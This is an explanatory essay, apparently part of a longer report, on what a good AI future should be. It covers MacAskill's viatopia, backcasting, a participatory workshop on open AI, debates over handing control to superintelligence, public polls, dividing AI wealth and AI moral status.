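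- The conditions are general, but hardly concrete enough to tell anyone what to do.
- Several overlap. Avoiding war, for instance, is part of keeping catastrophic risk low.

MacAskill calls the list an illustration, so these are faults in a draft. Following Holmberg and Robèrt's approach, one could improve it by listing the ways a society could permanently lose its ability to steer and ruling out each one. In a comment on the essay, Charbel Raphael sketches something like this for organisations that build superintelligence. His principles include no irreversible lock-in and no dangerous concentration of power.

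### What MacAskill has added since January 2026

MacAskill promised later essays on what viatopia would look like in practice. As of June 2026, Forethought's list of his articles, *William MacAskill*, had no second essay with "viatopia" in its title, although several cover related subjects, such as an international convention on AI. The fullest account is the April interview, which Wiblin (2026) summarises in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*.

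In the 80,000 Hours transcript, MacAskill says a description of viatopia has to answer four questions: how widely power is spread, who has it (including whether AI systems or future generations do), when society makes its biggest decisions, and by what procedure. He says the questions matter more than his current answers, which keep changing.

He does favour spreading power widely. He thinks any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views, and that people who seize total power tend to be worse than average. He hopes groups with different values would trade. For instance, people who care mostly about the Earth could look after it, while those who want as many happy lives as possible settle distant stars. Each group might get nearly everything it wanted without agreeing on what is good.

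His biggest worry about this is extortion. If animal lovers pay farmers to close factory farms, someone else could threaten to open a worse one unless the animal lovers pay again.

### Working back from very low catastrophic risk

The following table is an attempt to apply the backward step to two of MacAskill's conditions. It builds on proposals from the interview, but the twofold threshold is only an example.

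| | Very low catastrophic risk | Preserved options |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | How much AI speeds up AI research | Missions sent to settle other star systems |
| Threshold | Twice the speed of human researchers alone, after which development needs international approval | None before 2100 |
| Earlier step | A register of AI chips and equipment to monitor them | Governments agree to refuse permission for such missions |

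Nobody can measure catastrophic risk directly, so the first indicator uses something easier to observe. MacAskill wants a "red line" that would show when AI had begun to improve itself at a dangerous rate. A panel of experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, perhaps with some sceptics, would decide when developers had crossed it. Governments would then meet to agree on what to do.

He supports slowing down at that point but thinks a halt to training now could do harm. Less careful companies would catch up with the leaders, and everyone could keep accumulating chips. That accumulation raises the same "dry tinder" problem that Davidson sees in *Plan A*.

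To enforce a slowdown at the red line, governments would need to already know where the chips are and be able to monitor their use. Scott Alexander estimated for *Plan A* that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, so work on it should start at least two years before AI doubles the speed of research.

The plan stalls here because nobody knows when the equipment will be needed. Its lead time is known, but it has no fixed date to count back from, unlike the IEA's milestone for petrol cars. The only safe answer is to begin now, which is reasonable advice but doesn't provide a schedule.

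A second difficulty is that the speed of AI research doesn't measure the risk. A world below the threshold could still face a serious danger from engineered diseases, for example. Experience couldn't confirm that the risk was very low either, since it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to establish that it was below 0.1 per cent a year. Governments can use the red line to judge when to pay attention, but not to confirm that they have reached viatopia.

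### Working back from preserved options

The rule against interstellar settlement comes from MacAskill, who calls such rules "lock-out" because they prevent one option to preserve others. The first settlers to reach another star might gain an advantage that later ones could never overcome, so he would postpone the decision to settle until society is better able to make it.

This is easier to plan from because the date is fixed, a large mission to another star would be hard to hide, and governments are already responsible for what private companies do in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires them to authorise and supervise it. The earliest step would be an agreement not to authorise settlement missions, preferably made while nobody can launch one and governments would give up little by agreeing. The agreement would also have to define settlement so that scientific probes could continue.

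However, MacAskill gives no basis for the 2100 date, and the rule does not specify what society must have learned by then. If the rule simply expired, rival countries might spend the 2090s preparing to launch on the first permitted day.

The rule also protects only one group of options. People could lose others through a permanent dictatorship, or by giving AI systems powers they could not take back. Unlike carbon dioxide, openness has no unit of measurement. Counting the irreversible decisions that a society has not yet made would not be enough, because some matter vastly more than others, and weighing them requires the judgement about good futures that viatopia was meant to postpone.

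### Where the conditions conflict

Keeping risk low can conflict with keeping options open. If many groups could each cause a catastrophe, reducing their number makes survival more likely, but it also makes it more likely that one group ends up deciding the whole future. MacAskill acknowledges that many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrated power because it improves the odds of survival, and he calls their view "not an insane" one.

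He argues that a coalition of five democracies would be safer than one country building superintelligence alone, because the five are unlikely to all become authoritarian. Suppose each country independently has a 20 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian and a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The results over 50 years are as follows.

| Countries with superintelligence | At least one causes a catastrophe | All become authoritarian | Either |
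|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 per cent | 20 per cent | 23.9 per cent |
| 2 | 9.5 per cent | 4 per cent | 13.1 per cent |
| 3 | 13.9 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 14.6 per cent |
| 5 | 22.1 per cent | 0.03 per cent | 22.2 per cent |

With these invented numbers, two countries are safest. If the yearly risk of catastrophe were ten times smaller, four would be. A joint project might do better than it does in the table, since its members would share one system and could check each other. But democracies could also fail together for the same reason. The best number of countries depends on risks that nobody can estimate well, and on whether a permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction.

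The conditions of stability and openness also conflict, because arrangements that are hard to overturn are a kind of lock-in. MacAskill's model is the convention that wrote the United States Constitution, which fixed a procedure and left most outcomes open. But even people who mean to fix only a procedure can end up protecting something terrible, as the convention did when it barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves.

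### Whether markets would be enough

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Simon argues that a new vision may be unnecessary. Economists have proved that markets without failures lead to efficient outcomes. On this view, governments only need to prevent monopolies, including a monopoly on superintelligence, and tax activities that harm others. People's choices would then determine the future without anyone designing it.

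Ord replies that efficiency is a much weaker result than Simon suggests. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing, so a world with one very rich person and eight billion miserable ones can be efficient. A related theorem shows that markets can reach any efficient outcome, including the best one, but only after the right redistribution of wealth, which may have to be enormous. Simon accepts that redistribution is essential but still thinks existing institutions might handle it.

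Simon's proposal has a practical advantage, since governments already measure market shares and collect taxes. It is weakest on catastrophic risk, because a tax on dangerous AI research would have to reflect the expected damage, and nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. Future generations also cannot buy anything today, so prices reflect their interests only as far as living people care about them. Markets could be an important part of viatopia, as Simon suggests, but the other conditions would still be necessary.

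### Whose options to preserve

Keeping options open favours some people over others. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods are more useful for some ways of life than for others. Wealth and free choice help someone with individual ambitions more than someone who believes that a good life requires a whole community to share one faith. MacAskill's conditions have the same bias, because a believer who is certain of the truth has little reason to value a society that keeps reconsidering it.

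Waiting also has drawbacks for people who are ill now, who may die before a cautious society develops the medicines that would have saved them. Popper insisted that the living have claims of their own. People also disagree about when the waiting should end. A reader of Forethought's newsletter version of the essay would like viatopia "all the way down", with no final choice, whereas MacAskill treats it as a stage on the way to something else.

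No one wants to preserve every option. Setting up a permanent tyranny is an option, and MacAskill's conditions are meant to steer society away from it. Preserving options makes most sense as a rule against irreversible decisions, except those that prevent something worse. That is a defensible moral position, but its supporters have to argue for it and for each exception, as they would for any other goal.

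## Who decides what a good AI outcome is

MacAskill alone wrote the conditions for viatopia, and six people wrote *AI 2040*. Participatory backcasting would give many more people a say in the end state, but researchers have rarely tried it for AI. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt, a two-day workshop on how open AI should be. Developers of open AI publish some or all of a model's parts, such as its weights, code and training data, so that others can study, change and reuse them.

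### A ten-year vision for open AI

The organisers wanted technical experts as well as people who work on equality, human rights or the environment. They drew on a list of 88 people plus 12 nominees, and 75 registered. Of these, 41 worked in academia, 15 in civil society, 11 in industry, seven in government and one at a foundation. Most lived in the United States, and a few came from Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico, Nigeria and the United Kingdom.

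After a day of talks, participants spent the second day in groups of seven to nine. They had to "picture the world you want to live in" ten years ahead and work backward to the kinds of openness, governance and design that could make it possible. They then proposed actions based on their visions and listed questions for researchers.

The visions had a lot in common. Everyone would have the resources to live a dignified life, and people would control their own data. Communities and trusted public institutions would share power over AI. AI would strengthen human relationships without replacing them, and it would do less environmental damage. Participants wanted society to treat AI systems as a digital commons that everyone helps to look after. The visions did not include superintelligence, although the AI Futures Project expects it by 2030 unless governments intervene.

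The actions fell into eight areas.

| Area | Examples of proposed actions |
|---|---|
| Definitions of openness | Laws that compel companies to open their models, fully or under conditions |
| Evaluation | Shared standards for releasing models and datasets |
| Responsibility | Safeguards against misuse, and smaller models in place of endless scaling |
| Governance | Real decision-making power for communities, and stricter rules for public purchasing |
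| Inclusion | AI education and community-led development |
| Infrastructure | Public computing power and a "public option" for AI |
| Funding | Stable public money and pay for contributors |
| Applications | Open models for health care, climate research and public services |

None of these has a date, a number or an organisation that has agreed to carry it out, so the workshop left the same gap that Wangel found in sustainability backcasts.

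Participants agreed most easily about the distant future and disagreed once they had to choose actions. One group wrote that openness is "compulsory" and also that models should be closed "when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". The proposals included a legal "safe harbor" for developers of open models and a law making developers liable for foreseeable harm. Some participants valued openness for its own sake, while others valued it only when it helped communities. Some mainly wanted developers to release more, but others pointed out that a published model is of little use to people without the training or computers to run it. They also disagreed about whether openness would spread power by itself or only if more people helped to build and govern the systems.

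Smith and colleagues see these as real differences in values and did not try to resolve them, because pressure to reach consensus can silence minorities. That is a good reason in a workshop, but a parliament drafting a liability law must decide whether to exempt open developers. "Shared prosperity" was easy to agree on partly because it is compatible with either decision.

The organisers also shaped the result by choosing the subject and the participants, much as Dutch officials had set the factor 20 goal before anyone else joined. Participants could describe any future they liked, but people who had come to discuss openness were unlikely to conclude that it hardly mattered. Smith and colleagues acknowledge possible selection bias and do not present the group as a sample of the public.

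### Three manifestos and the rules they imply

Different workshop participants would probably have described a different future. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts from groups that would disagree about almost everything on the workshop's list. The texts are one by MIRI, which also produced the draft treaty; the "techno-optimist" manifesto of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies how AI harms marginalised people.

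| | MIRI (2025) | Andreessen (2023) | DAIR (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most urgent problem | Human extinction | Stagnation and excessive regulation | Inequality that AI makes worse |
| Who comes first | Humanity as a whole | Entrepreneurs and engineers, whose success should benefit everyone | Marginalised communities |
| Rules that follow | An international halt, with an "off switch" | As few as possible | Community control, including a right to refuse a technology |

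Suppose a hospital buys a small AI system that misses more illnesses in patients from one ethnic minority than in other patients. MIRI's rules would not affect it, because the system could never threaten humanity. Andreessen would expect a competitor to sell a better one. Under DAIR's approach, the patients' community would have helped design the system and could have rejected it. MIRI would worry first about a secret project to build superintelligence, which community control would do little to detect.

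Oldenburg and Papyshev object that all three texts treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. This is a little unfair to MIRI, because "Superintelligence will kill us unless governments stop it" is a conditional forecast, and backcasters need such a forecast to know whether present trends will miss their goal. The comparison also rests on only one text from each camp. Oldenburg and Papyshev find similar ideas in government policy, such as the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in a 2023 American executive order, but they acknowledge that they have not shown how those ideas entered policy.

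They would prefer governments to judge rules by observable results and keep revising them. This would work well for the hospital, since doctors can count missed illnesses and replace the software, but it would work poorly for extinction risk, because nobody could revise the rules after an extinction.

### The dispute over human control

The companies building the most advanced AI have not agreed on an end state either. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reports that many people at Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. They argue that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, it would be irrational, or even wrong, to refuse. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if the cars prove safer than human drivers.

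The report attributed similar views to Dario Amodei, who had said that in "life-critical" cases people would want to turn decisions over to AI. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said people should have agency over the future.

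Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, but Axios stood by its report. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern and has mixed views on letting it complete tasks. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him about the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

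The stated positions of rivals Altman and Amodei are close, and both have called handing society over to AI a "terrible idea". But it is hard to draw a line between delegating tasks to AI and handing over government. A city could let AI systems run its traffic, then its hospitals, then its budget, each time because they did the job better, and end up with a government that no longer decided much.

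Outside observers disagree about whether Amodei really rejects handoverism. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' more explicit remarks point towards a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, but thinks that no AI company has a workable alternative to a handover. The only alternative Mowshowitz knows of that isn't at least as bad is to avoid building superintelligence.

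Some people in the AI industry expect humans to hand over control to AI without wanting it to happen. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) criticises this assumption, although Ball works for OpenAI. Ball told a Harvard audience that it is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an employee of a leading laboratory likewise says that rule by AI is "not my preferred outcome" but sees no other option. Energy planners of the 1970s also treated rising demand as inevitable.

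It is hard to know how common such views are. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, but Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing it. At least one detailed plan, *AI 2040*, includes a limited handover.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed its own end state in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

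It does suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. Perplexity is reasonable for comparing models with each other but poor for comparing them with people. In 2022 the AI safety group Redwood Research found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models, so by this measure AI overtook humans long before it threatened anyone's control of the future.

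OpenAI says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. But the company has proposed the scale society would use to decide, and the same model could fall well above or below a limit on a different scale.

### Views on speed and views on the goal

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Question wording explains some of the range. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) finds that many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, as 37 per cent did in a recent Pew survey. Even in that survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

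Over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligence, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

A planner can't learn from any of this what kind of future the public wants. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a permanent ban, better protection for workers or a few more years to adapt. Pollsters have asked much less about the goal, and the answers mostly concern who should be in charge. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten want AI kept under human control. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports on another poll, and its title states the finding.

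Blue Rose Research came closer to asking about the end state when it polled roughly 2,000 Americans on Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that they did not find these visions desirable. This is useful evidence against the visions, but it doesn't show what people would choose instead.

Deliberative exercises give people more time to think, but the large ones so far have had a narrow subject. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The same year Meta and Stanford University brought together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Participants could influence how a product behaved, but the companies chose the questions, and neither exercise asked whether the companies should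 build superintelligence or what kind of society it should lead to.

### A public veto on superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, would give the public much more power. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised the statement. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including figures as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama.

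People with such different ideals could sign the statement because it doesn't set out an ideal. It defines a negative end state, giving the public a veto over one technology without requiring them to choose a future.

Ball objected in 2025 that nobody could turn the statement into policy. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published a month later answers much of this objection. But it does not settle what public buy-in means, and it would let the United States and China end the halt without asking their citizens.

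The statement does not specify how many people have to agree, in which countries, or who would judge. Suppose governments decided that development could resume once fewer than 60 per cent of people thought AI was moving too fast. Even within one country, whether it could resume would have depended on which 2026 poll they used. Americans and Chinese might also agree to proceed while people elsewhere, who face the same risk, did not.

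A vote would be clearer than a poll because it has a date and a result, but whoever writes the question would still have power over the outcome. Sweden's 1980 referendum offered only different ways of phasing out nuclear power, and a referendum on superintelligence could likewise offer only different ways of building it.

### Whether a few people are setting the goal

Critics of the AI industry think a small group has already chosen the future for everyone else. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that companies use the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to override every other goal. AGI is roughly AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed the climate effects of data centres because AGI might have the best chance of solving climate change. O'Sullivan (2025),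 in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

Altman (2026) accepts part of the concern in *Our principles*, where he hopes for "widespread flourishing" but warns that a small group could hold the power. An Anthropic researcher quoted by Teslo was blunter. He expected nearly everyone to become unemployable, thought they should be angry with people like him, and added, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people."

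Part of AI Now's case is weaker than it was in 2025, when it relied on a survey in which 76 per cent of AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would lead to AGI. Mills reports that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have since convinced insiders that superintelligence is close. If they are right, it matters more who chose the goal, because the companies may reach it.

People who warn about AI can reply that they are not imposing an ideal. As Popper and Sen both argued, people can recognise a great evil without agreeing on a perfect society, and the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence did so.

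The reply works well for extinction, which almost nobody wants, but less well when people have to decide which danger comes first or who should bear the burden of preventing it. MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR each name an urgent danger, and the one Andreessen names is the regulation that MIRI wants. People who are ill now, and have most to lose from a halt, may accept that the danger is real and still want a say in what is done about it.

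### Sharing the wealth from AI

Every account of success has to include a division of AI's profits, so that division is a good test. The citizens' dividend in *AI 2040* goes only to Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's people. If the United States shared the same money equally with everyone in the world, each person would get about $1,000 instead of $25,000 in 2033, and $64,000 instead of $1.6 million in 2035.

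People can settle part of what counts as a good outcome by identifying a danger to avoid. If AI takes most people's jobs, they could become destitute, and people with very different politics could agree on a minimum income to prevent that. But they could still disagree about how to divide what remains after everybody has enough, or whether an American should receive more than a Nigerian. The critics are right that a few authors have made those choices for everyone, though they could hardly avoid it, since a detailed plan has to contain some number.

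Public opinion is only a limited guide to what a good AI outcome is. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, surveyed people in 11 countries in spring 2024. Demand for strict rules on AI at work was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and fell sharply when companies also created new jobs. People evidently care about who gains and who loses, but these results do not show whether they would accept a dividend in place of a job.

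Amodei described a more radical possible economy in a 2024 essay, though not as a plan. AI systems might distribute resources according to what they judged worth rewarding in people, perhaps on the basis of human values. Dividing wealth would then be part of the handover to AI that he now rejects.

A bad first formula for an AI dividend matters less if voters can change it. Governments often revise taxes and pensions, and they could revise the dividend too, as long as they still controlled the companies and machines that funded it. Planners therefore have more reason to protect that control than to perfect the formula in advance.

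### Whether AI systems have moral status

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. If some AI systems can suffer, a future that is excellent for people could be terrible overall. But giving AI systems rights would sacrifice human interests for nothing if none of them can suffer. Overlooking AI suffering and granting rights needlessly are both urgent dangers, and they call for opposite policies, so recognizing them does not settle which policy to choose.

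A vote cannot settle the question either. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to other minds, one in five American adults thought that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have feelings, but a survey cannot establish whether they are right. AI systems also have no vote, so a majority could protect its own interests at their expense, as majorities have often done with animals.

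In the survey, 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI, which would avoid the choice. A company could not tell whether it was obeying such a ban, because scientists have no agreed test for sentience. MIRI faced a similar problem with superintelligence and proposed limiting training compute instead, but no known quantity tracks sentience even as well as compute tracks superintelligence.

Giving AI systems votes would be unwise whether or not they can suffer. *AI 2040* describes a future in which companies run billions of expert-level systems. If each had a vote, they could outnumber human voters, and whoever owned the most computers could decide an election by making more copies. Governments could refuse to give AI systems votes while researchers study whether they can suffer. They could also forbid cruelty to these systems in the meantime, which would require little sacrifice.
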